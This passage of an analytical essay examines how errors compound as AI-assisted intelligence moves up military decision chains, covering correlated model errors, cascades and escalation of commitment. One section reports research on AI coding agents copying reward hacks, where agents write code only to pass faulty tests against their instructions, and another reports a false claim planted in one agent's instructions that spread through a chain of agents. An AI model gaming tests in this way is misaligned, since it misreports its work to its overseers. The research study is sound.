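Nobody appears to have followed an AI-written summary up a real chain of command, but several experiments cover single steps. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing "was" to "is", and turning a finding into a recommendation. By this measure, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 89 of the summaries of them by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and 65 of those by ChatGPT-4o. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

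Most models did worse when told to be accurate, drawing broad conclusions in more of their summaries. When the prompt told DeepSeek not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of its summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24.

Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for physicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

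In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that some of this reflects a difference of genre. Abstracts are unusually restrained, and when a paper says coffee "did not" increase something, a summary that says it "does not" may be drawing a fair inference. The objection has some force, particularly about tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that many of the broadened claims still contained a "may" or a "suggests". They measured how widely a claim applied, which is related to how much doubt it expressed but isn't the same.

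In a newer study, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured doubt directly. They had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. They checked this judge against 129 people, who often disagreed with one another. The judge matched their average view better than a typical individual did. The table gives results for the largest model tested from each of three companies. Its figures for lowered certainty are the total minus the rises.

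| Model | Science rewritten as news: certainty raised | Lowered | Radiology paraphrased: certainty raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

With the radiology sentences, all three models added certainty more often than they removed it. With science news, the pattern varied by model, and GPT-5.4 removed certainty about twice as often as it added it. Claude had a clean record in the earlier study but not in this one, though the two studies measured different things. As a rough comparison, journalists had changed the certainty of the same kind of findings in about 24 per cent of existing news items, well below the rate for any of these models.

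Intelligence reports probably resemble the radiology sentences more closely than the news sentences, since they describe a particular case in careful, graded language. The radiology sentences also fared worst when a model repeatedly rewrote its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five, while the share it had made less certain barely changed. Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came in the first rewrite. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) similarly reports that distortion builds up in machine translation as the chain gets longer.

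Explicitly telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty cut changes in the news task from 64 to 42 per cent. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. That removes the bias across many reports, but a commander reading a single report may still see a judgment stated with too much or too little certainty.

Whole documents gave milder results. When models worked on complete radiology reports, Belem and colleagues found changed certainty in only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences they could match, though they had not validated this version of the test against human readers. *SciZoom* (2026), which tests summaries of research papers at several lengths, found that less than 0.4 per cent of the shorter versions contradicted the longer ones. But a summary that changes "may be a depot" to "is a depot" overstates its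 source without contradicting it. More than 89 per cent of the shorter versions followed logically from the longer ones, so up to a tenth may have overstated them in this way.

People also lose information when they pass reports along a chain. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), volunteers summarised other volunteers' summaries of scientific studies. They preserved the outcomes and conclusions least well, and less important facts about the studies' participants comparatively well. No experiment cited here puts people and current models through the same chain of reports, so how they compare over several levels is still unknown.

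### Could AI carry doubts upward better than people do?

Software could also be the remedy. A staff officer has an afternoon to write two pages, but a program can attach the photograph, the 71 per cent and the name of every source to each claim, and keep them attached through any number of summaries. It could multiply the three 80 per cent figures automatically. If an informant turned out to be a fabricator, it could within seconds find every document that relied on that informant, a recall system the agencies lacked in 2003.

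How well this works depends on what the software passes on. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), AI agents that each held part of the evidence reported only probabilities to the next stage. In one task the agents were monitoring a machine, and their pieces of evidence were independent given the machine's state and what all the agents knew. A formula could then recover from the probabilities exactly the answer that the full evidence would have given. In a second task the agents had to work out whether sets of specifications were compatible, so each piece mattered only in combination with the others. The probabilities led to the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when a model received the specifications themselves. At least two of the three models had calculated their probabilities perfectly, so the loss came from reporting only probabilities. The lorries and the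 depot are evidence of the second kind, and the commander could not have learned from exact probabilities for each that one depended on the other.

*LProp* (2026) points out that a bare score also leaves out what else might be true. Given "Depot, 71 per cent; otherwise probably a grain store", the commander would have known what to check, and harvest time would have been a good time to check it. But each extra detail gives the next system more to process and the next person more to read.

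Developers are trying several formats. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the first agent must hand over its answer with a sentence copied from the source, an account of what might be wrong, and a mark for high or low confidence. This would preserve much of what the two-page summary lost. However, the instructions call for a "high" mark whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so an answer with a 51 per cent chance of being right would get the same mark as a near-certain one. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), whose title refers to the way doubts disappear when one agent hands work to another, proposes passing on a representation taken from the model's internal state instead of a score or a verbal explanation. This might help the next agent, but a commander could not read it.

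Linking claims to sources is already practical. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the research, mentions a system whose intelligence reports cite their sources with 96 per cent accuracy. The review finds no evidence yet that such reports lead to better decisions. An accurate citation shows where a claim came from, but not whether the source was telling the truth. Perfect citations in the 2002 estimate would have led readers to Curveball, who was lying, though they would also have shown how much of the case rested on one person.

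Someone still has to follow the links. Good software could have let a reader get from the 500 tons to the tanker truck in two clicks. But the managers who approved intelligence reports in 2002 could already ask to see the raw reporting, and they often didn't look at it.

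## Do small errors cancel out or add up?

An obvious objection to the border story is that an army makes thousands of small mistakes and most of them cancel out. One analyst mistakes a grain shed for a depot, another mistakes a depot for a grain shed, and headquarters still counts roughly the right number of depots. If errors usually cancel out like this, senior commanders don't need to worry about mistakes made at lower levels.

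### What averaging can and cannot remove

The objection is sound when the errors are independent. Suppose 25 analysts separately estimate how many soldiers are camped across the border. A typical estimate is off by 1,000, but the analysts have no overall tendency to guess too high or too low. The average of all 25 estimates will typically be off by only 200, because the high guesses offset the low ones.

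It works less well when the errors resemble one another. Let s² be the variance of a single judgment (its average squared error), n the number of judgments, and r the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The variances of the n judgments sum to ns², and the covariances between them sum to n(n − 1)rs². Averaging divides each judgment by n, so dividing the total by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so the variance of the average cannot fall below rs² however many judgments the army adds. With a correlation of 0.25, the average of 25 analysts' estimates is typically off by about 530 soldiers, and the average of a million would still typically be off by about 500.

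Shared premises and shared databases are among the things that raise r. If the army's manual tells everyone to assume ten soldiers to a tent and the neighbouring army puts six in each, every estimate based on tents will be too high. Similarly, once someone has entered the depot in a shared database, such as the army's digital map, the people studying lorry traffic and the people studying radio signals will both interpret their evidence with a depot in mind.

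Errors add up most directly when everyone uses the same model. When analysts examined images themselves, different people misidentified different sheds. If every base uses the same software, it may misidentify a shed with wide doors and a gravel yard at all of them. This is one way AI could make errors more dangerous even if it makes fewer of them than people did.

### How independent are different AI models?

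Even if an army buys its models from several companies, the models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33 per cent of the time. But one pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and the companies had announced no connection between the two.

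Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

Rearranging the variance formula shows that n judgments whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people was taken as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of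 the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of such items. By the same formula, the commander's five signs of an attack are equivalent to only three independent signs if their errors have an average correlation of one-sixth.

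In Kohli's tests, samples of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes. This comparison is biased in people's favor, because a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

How often models fail together also depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed on the same 5 per cent of problems in a mathematics benchmark, so no way of combining their answers could have got those right. In a test of graduate-level science, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models, but someone would still have had to work out which answer was correct.

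### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Organisations often combine judgments by passing a proposal from one reviewer to another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging reviewers. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a proposal before it goes ahead. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve it alone.

Suppose each reviewer passes 20 per cent of bad proposals and 80 per cent of good ones. The table shows what happens with two reviewers.

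| Arrangement | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 80% |
| Hierarchy, independent reviewers | 4% | 64% |
| Hierarchy, second reviewer often copies | 16% | 76% |
| Polyarchy, independent reviewers | 36% | 96% |

A hierarchy stops more bad proposals but also rejects more good ones. Whether a hierarchy is better depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An army that fears a surprise attack might let any unit raise the alarm, accepting many false alarms, but require several approvals before moving a brigade.

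Those approvals protect the army only if each reviewer judges the proposal independently. In the third row, the second reviewer copies the first's approval three times in four and judges independently otherwise. The second reviewer therefore passes 80 per cent of the bad proposals that the first let through, 75 per cent by copying and 5 per cent (a fifth of the remaining quarter) by mistake. Since the first reviewer let through 20 per cent, 16 per cent of all bad proposals get past both. The organisation pays two reviewers but gets little more protection than one would give. A manager who signs a report because a respected colleague has already signed it is copying in this sense, and some of those who approved intelligence reports on Iraq may have done the same.

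Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two reviewers accepting the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, the share both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.75, this again gives 16 per cent. The formula also shows why using different models is not enough, since a second model that makes different mistakes helps little if it also makes more of them. Gorbett and his co-authors used simple classifiers to read pairs of models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly.

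Concentrating judgment in one place also makes results more variable. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) illustrates this with investment managers. Splitting a fortune among many managers of similar ability gives the same expected return as trusting it all to one, but with smaller swings. By analogy, an army that uses a single model everywhere may make no more mistakes on average than one that uses twenty, but its mistakes are more likely to happen at the same time.

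### Information cascades

People sometimes copy one another for good reasons. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who can see one another's choices may all repeat the same mistake. They called this an informational cascade.

Suppose analysts examine the shed one after another, each with a different image. Any one image has a 70 per cent chance of giving the right impression. Each analyst writes "depot" or "grain" in a shared file, where later analysts can read the verdicts but cannot see the images. The shed holds grain, but the first two analysts have misleading images and write "depot". The third analyst's image suggests grain, but the two earlier verdicts outweigh it, so the third also writes "depot".

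The fourth analyst learns nothing from that third verdict, because the third analyst would have written "depot" whatever the image showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also writes "depot". Everyone afterwards does the same, so a file with 100 entries contains the evidence of only two people.

If analysts toss a coin whenever the evidence is balanced, about one long file in four will end up wrong. That is hardly better than a single analyst's error rate of 30 per cent. If all 100 analysts had written down their own impressions before opening the file, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

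Software can start a cascade by itself. If analysts believe that its labels are right 85 per cent of the time and their own impressions 70 per cent, each can reasonably defer to the label. A hundred analysts may then confirm the label without adding any evidence. Anyone who later counts the confirmations as evidence will be far too confident, even though no analyst relied on the software more than its accuracy warranted.

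Because cascades rest on so little evidence, one clearly better observation can end them, such as a photograph of combine harvesters outside the shed. But later analysts have to be able to see the photograph. If the file recorded only the verdict "grain", it would look like one vote against a hundred.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

AI systems increasingly carry out long tasks in which each step builds on the last. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never corrects itself, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is 90 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small improvements in accuracy therefore compound over a long task, just as small errors do.

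This calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout, so Sinha and his co-authors tested whether it does. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words came up one at a time. Then they altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored only whether the model had updated the total correctly, so an old mistake carried forward did not count as a new one. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. They suggest that this happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

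Larger models were no less prone to this effect. But it disappeared in versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason in writing before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so the problem is probably smaller than it was, although the experiment tested only one family of reasoning models for this effect.

Those models may have avoided the effect because their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Not referring back works well for keeping a running total when the original numbers are still available. An intelligence system can't always work this way, because people often want it to build on last week's assessment and may not have kept all the information behind that assessment.

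### Teams of agents

Developers also combine models into teams of agents, which are programs that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis and software repair. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In another, a coordinating agent checked the outputs before they were joined.

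The researchers report that errors were amplified 17.2 times among separate agents and 4.4 times in a team with a coordinator. They estimated these figures from logs of the agents' work, as a measure of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The figures do not mean that a team was 17 times as likely to give a wrong answer. The separate agents failed 63 per cent of their tasks, compared with 53 per cent for a single agent and 54 per cent for the team with a coordinator. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure did not significantly predict success.

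The separate agents did worst because independent errors cancel only if someone compares the results, and here nobody did. The coordinator helped greatly with financial analysis, where agents could divide up the work, but made results worse in a planning game where each step depended on the one before.

The best models in these tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old or more. The researchers found that much the same arrangements suited newer models outside the main analysis. That suggests the choice of arrangement still matters, but it doesn't show whether errors now grow less within a team.

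A chain of agents can also pass along a single false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one in the first agent's instructions, and the other agents adopted it step by step.

### Copying what the system has accepted

Agents can pick up bad practices from one another, as well as false claims. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated.

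The label mattered, but rejected cheats still did harm. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents permission to cheat and a working method, and a rejected cheat still supplies the method.

Corrections worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning went on to cheat. When the same warning was about a cheat labelled as accepted, 82 per cent did. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

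Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem within the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

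Newer models are not consistently better. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 96 per cent of those running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 86 per cent for the much older GPT-4.1 and 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Its developer, Anthropic, may be making steady progress, but Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Resistance seems to depend more on the particular model and the setting than on the model's age.

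Cheating on a test differs from mistaking a shed for a depot, because these agents could not pass honestly and so had a reason to copy that an image analyst would lack. The experiments are still relevant to how errors add up, because they show how much an official mark of acceptance can change what later agents do with the same piece of work. In a shared database, an unchecked label may look much like an approved one.

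### Interacting components

Military decision-support systems combine many components, and an error in one can affect others in ways their designers did not expect. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) call the growing number of possible interactions interactive complexity. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. An error in one may have a "domino effect" on the rest. Assaad and Williams call it nonlinear complexity when the final effect has no direct or obvious relation to its cause, which makes the original mistake hard to find.

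Their example is an imagined system that advises leaders on whether to use force. One set of models looks for signs of conflict in sensor data, such as missile launches or unusual traffic. Another searches intelligence reports and news for anything out of the ordinary. Their combined threat analysis goes to the leader and to a third set of models, which recommends a strategy. Those models learned from civilian data gathered in peacetime and may misjudge how an adversary behaves on the edge of war.

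The leader in this example receives a threat analysis and a recommendation that uses the analysis as an input, so their agreement is no evidence that the threat is real. The data may also come from different times. If a sensor reports within seconds and a human source within days, the system may treat events from different times as simultaneous.

Assaad and Williams have no data on how often such failures occur. Counting pairs of components also exaggerates the danger, because engineers can isolate components or have one check another. Their argument is most useful as a reason to test components together as well as individually, since a component might pass its own test and still turn another component's small mistake into a larger one.

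### When errors cancel and when they build

Errors tend to cancel when people judge separately, using different evidence, and someone compares the results before anyone acts. The mistakes also have to go in both directions, and both kinds have to reach the person doing the comparison. Suppose an army's software labels 20 grain sheds as depots and 20 depots as grain sheds. Its total number of depots is still right. But a summary of threatening signs leaves out anything labeled a grain shed, so the 20 false depots may appear in it without the 20 missed ones to offset them.

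Errors tend to add up when one judgment becomes an input to the next, when reviewers see a verdict before the evidence, or when everyone depends on the same model or database. A yes-or-no decision can then turn a modest error into a large one. For example, if a commander will move a brigade after four signs of an attack and already has three real ones, a single mistaken report of a depot is enough to trigger the move.

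Whether errors add up also depends on how soon events reveal them. An army's fuel estimates may come from hundreds of clerks, some too high and some too low, and the army corrects them every week by checking the tanks. Analysts watching for an invasion share software and expectations, so they may make the same mistakes, and they may wait years to learn which of their labels were wrong.

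## Why are failing commitments hard to reverse?

The brigade stayed at the border after the second analyst's correction. Perhaps the commander could not bear to admit a mistake, or perhaps the neighbour's troops had made withdrawal too dangerous. An observer would struggle to tell these explanations apart. The difference matters because a new commander might not share the old one's pride but would still face the same troops.

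### Staw's experiment

Research on escalation of commitment goes back to a business exercise from the 1970s. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had 240 business students play a senior finance executive at a company with falling earnings. The exercise began in 1967. The directors had decided to spend an extra $10 million on research and development in one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Students chose the division after studying ten years of financial figures. They also justified the choice in writing and put their names on every page, to make them feel responsible for it. (When Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the exercise to a language model, they replaced the signatures with a warning that its job depended on sound judgment.)

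The exercise then jumped to 1972. Some students learned that their division had improved while the other declined, and some learned the reverse. They could now divide $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. Other students read that another executive had made the 1967 decision, then saw the same kinds of results and divided the same $20 million.

The table shows the average amount that students gave in 1972 to the division chosen in 1967.

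| Who chose the division in 1967 | It then improved | It then declined |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another executive | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students who had picked a division and watched it decline gave it nearly two-thirds of the money, $3.64 million more than students who had inherited the same failing choice. When the division had done well, having chosen it made a difference of only $0.83 million. Staw attributed the larger gap to self-justification, meaning that people invest more in the hope of proving their first decision right.

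Giving money to a declining division can be sensible, since research might help it more than it would help a healthy one. Even students with no earlier decision to defend gave slightly more to a division that had declined than to one that had improved. The evidence of bias is the difference in funding between students who had made the earlier choice and students who had inherited it.

### Attempts to repeat it

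Other researchers have had trouble reproducing that gap. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which Staw's students had given the most money, and found no escalation. Participants with some personality types cut the failing division's funding, while others gave the two divisions similar amounts.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the full exercise in Polish. They analysed answers from 365 people, about 50 per cent more than Staw had. Whether participants had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, whereas Staw's students had given more to a chosen division after it declined. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because only 11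 per cent of participants split the money equally, which was the easiest answer.

However, Białek and his co-authors left out the written justification, thinking it would confuse the results because explaining a choice also helps people remember the information behind it. But writing the justification may have helped make Staw's students feel responsible. If so, the effect might be stronger among officials, who routinely write and sign the case for a decision, than among people moving a slider in an online survey.

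Economists have tested the idea in experiments that usually pay people according to what they decide. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and when the news meant a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw in a preregistered replication, in which the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data.

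Evidence is similarly mixed for the related sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with something because they have already spent money, time or effort on it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was plainly better, but 23 per cent kept the worse ticket. The researchers estimate that only about a third of this came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. But Białek and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which participants showed the sunk-cost effect in imagined scenarios but the opposite effect when they made actual choices.

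In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, on the causes of escalation. Researchers had proposed causes including money already spent, responsibility for the first decision and a sense that the project was nearly finished. The meta-analysis supported several distinct causes, so a failure to reproduce Staw's result doesn't discredit the research as a whole. Sleesman and his colleagues also concluded that researchers had concentrated on projects and individual psychology and neglected social and structural causes. A meta-analysis can also exaggerate an effect if journals have been reluctant to publish studies that found none.

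It seems that people sometimes persist because they made the original decision, but this happens less reliably than Staw's table suggests. A commander who keeps a brigade in place is not necessarily defending an earlier choice.

### Do people simply prefer what they chose?

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues offer a different explanation of Staw's result. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, but some of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other division. The two groups therefore differed in their preferences as well as in whether they had made the choice.

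This could explain the whole difference even if no student was trying to justify a past decision. Suppose that half the students who inherited a failing division would have chosen it themselves, and that they gave it an average of $13.07 million, the same as the students who had actually chosen it. If the other half gave it an average of $5.79 million, the average for the whole group would be $9.43 million, which is the figure Staw found.

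*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments that tested the effect of responsibility while also measuring people's preferences. People who had inherited an option they liked reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had chosen it. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility had no further effect.

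This makes persistence look more reasonable, since someone who had good reasons for choosing an option may still have them after one bad result. But preferences can also distort how people interpret the next result. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for a decision interpreted later information in its favour, which partly explained why they reinvested more. Choosing an option may also make people like it more, in which case responsibility could increase reinvestment by strengthening their preference.

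The preference account predicts that a general who has always distrusted the neighbour will be slow to withdraw the brigade from the border, even if a predecessor sent it there. People may also feel bound by what somebody else has spent. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake because another person had put time, effort and money into making it. Someone who inherits a failing commitment may therefore feel some attachment to it even though they did not make it.

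### Persisting earns trust

Leaders may also persist because other people reward them for it. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments that recruited 3,888 people, with results based on the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks. Participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90 per cent of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. The executive either paid to finish the product or stopped. In earlier experiments with similar scenarios, the great majority of people refused to invest when nobody had yet spent anything.

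In the first experiment, participants rated the executive who carried on as having more integrity and goodwill than the one who stopped. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants seem to have admired the executive for sticking to a decision, without necessarily thinking it was a clever one.

In the second experiment, each participant received a small sum of money and could send any part of it to another player, who had supposedly faced the executive's choice. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player could return some of it. The other player was fictitious, so the experimenters could assign the choice at random. Participants sent 29 per cent more money to players who had persisted.

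That trust was partly deserved. In the third experiment, people who chose to persist later returned an average of 35 per cent of the money, compared with 31 per cent for people who chose to stop. People were no more likely to persist when they knew somebody would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed what others will think of them, so an actual audience has little further effect.

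These were online games for small sums, with no voters, allies or troops. A government might still be penalized in a similar way for changing its mind, whether or not the original decision was sound. Allies may trust a leader less for withdrawing a brigade, even after they learn about the grain shed. If so, the leader has a reason to keep a deployment that nobody would now order, even without being mistaken about the neighbour, the shed or the brigade's usefulness.

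### Obstacles that need no bias

Many commitments would be hard to undo even for a clear-headed leader with no attachment to the original decision. A company building a factory because of a mistaken forecast has signed contracts with builders and suppliers, who will want compensation if it cancels. Its rivals may have taken other sites and customers in the meantime.

Army movements are also hard to reverse because troops need transport, fuel and somewhere to go. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that France might stay out of the coming war, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the German army east against Russia alone. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the army went west. Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on the army's railways, later wrote a book arguing that the trains could have managed the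 change. Whoever was right, the Kaiser depended on planners who had spent years on a single plan to tell him what he could still reverse.

Public promises make it harder for leaders to back down. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home, and that this is why other states take such threats seriously. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected in 2011 that leaders rarely commit themselves so clearly, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Their objection weakens the general theory but applies less to the border story, where the government has already announced the deployment and allies have endorsed it.

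An adversary's reaction can make a false belief come true. The neighbour sent troops only because the brigade had arrived, but proving that the shed holds grain won't make those troops leave. An officer who opposes withdrawal can cite their presence as a reason to stay. People may even stop discussing the original mistake, because the neighbour appears to have behaved as the summary predicted.

Organisations can also lose the people they need to reverse a decision. Britain's only submarine builder lost so many experienced staff during a long gap in orders for nuclear submarines in the 1990s that it brought in an American company, Electric Boat, to help with the next class. The same could happen in image analysis. If an army buys labelling software and lets half its analysts leave, it can cancel the software licence in a day but may need years to train replacements. Until then, using software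 that mislabels sheds might be better than leaving images unexamined.

Such obstacles usually grow with time. On the first day, the brigade's commander could have turned around with little more than wasted fuel to explain. With each later day, the neighbour, the allies and the press had more opportunity to respond. An equally accurate correction can therefore be worth much less on the tenth day than on the first.

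### When AI becomes part of decisions on war

Adopting an AI system can also be a commitment, and a lasting one, because it affects many later decisions. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes path dependency from lock-in. Path dependency means that past decisions influence later ones, for example by making some options more expensive. Lock-in is stricter and means that a past decision effectively rules out the other options. An army whose software reads only one supplier's image format faces path dependency if it can afford to convert its archive, and lock-in if it cannot.

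Small early choices can make a failing commitment hard to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that path dependence applies to organisational, ethical and governance decisions as well as to machines. It gives the example of companies that release a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and companies that offer access only through their own servers. A company can withdraw a model from its servers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

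Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht (2024), in *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency*, apply the idea to decisions about whether to go to war. They warn that developers often have only a basic understanding of the ethics of their work, and that minor flaws made during development can escalate into harmful decisions. In the border story, a developer might have included only two labels for large rural buildings, "military" and "civilian", with no option for "unclear". Years later, when the developer has moved to another job, leaders could be weighing a war with evidence shaped by those two labels.

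*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines "integrators", the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. They work between developers, who may know little about politics or war, and leaders, who may know little about AI. The system they help to install limits which possibilities the leaders consider. For instance, because it learns from the past, it may not suggest a course of action that nobody has tried.

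The article also explains why problems may persist after deployment. Integrators may be outside consultants whom politicians and senior officers can overrule or dismiss, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about faults. Developers can't compare two versions of a system for decisions on war by giving each to a large group of users, as they would with an ordinary product, because too few people use it. There are also too few past decisions on war to learn much from, and each new decision involves new circumstances.

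They argue that nobody can check advice to go to war the way users can check a secret code. Users of a code know what they want from it, and it has failed if an enemy reads the message. With advice to go to war, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the system recommends a pre-emptive strike and the government follows it, no later event will show whether the neighbour would have attacked. Similarly, if no invasion comes, supporters of the brigade at the border can say that it worked.

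This argument is persuasive about the final recommendation but less so about the judgments underneath it. A person with a camera can check whether a shed contains grain, so an army could keep testing its software on such questions even though it can never test the advice as a whole. Their contrast with codes is also too simple. By their own account, American codebreakers learned of Japan's planned attack on Midway in 1942, and a year later they read a Japanese message giving the full itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto's flight, which American forces used to shoot him down. The Japanese navy could in principle have checked whether its codes had failed, but it went on trusting them.

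Others expect reversal to get harder. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that the opportunity to govern military AI effectively is closing as armed forces integrate it and institutions grow around it. Neither this warning nor the work by Müller and colleagues is based on a documented case of an army trying and failing to remove such a system from its decisions on war. The mechanism is plausible because older technologies and organisations have become entrenched in this way, but nobody has yet measured how strong it is for AI.

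### When persisting is rational

The standard advice is to ignore money that can't be recovered and compare the future consequences of continuing and stopping. Suppose a company has spent $60 million on the mistaken factory and needs another $40 million to finish it. The finished factory will be worth $50 million, and the half-built site would sell for $5 million today. Finishing brings in a net $10 million from now on, while stopping brings in $5 million. The company should finish, even though it will have spent a total of $100 million on a factory worth $50 million.

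If the forecast for the finished factory falls to $42 million, finishing brings in only $2 million and the company should stop. But suppose its contracts also impose $8 million in cancellation fees. Stopping would then lose $3 million, and finishing is again the better choice. In general, the company should continue if

V − C > S − F

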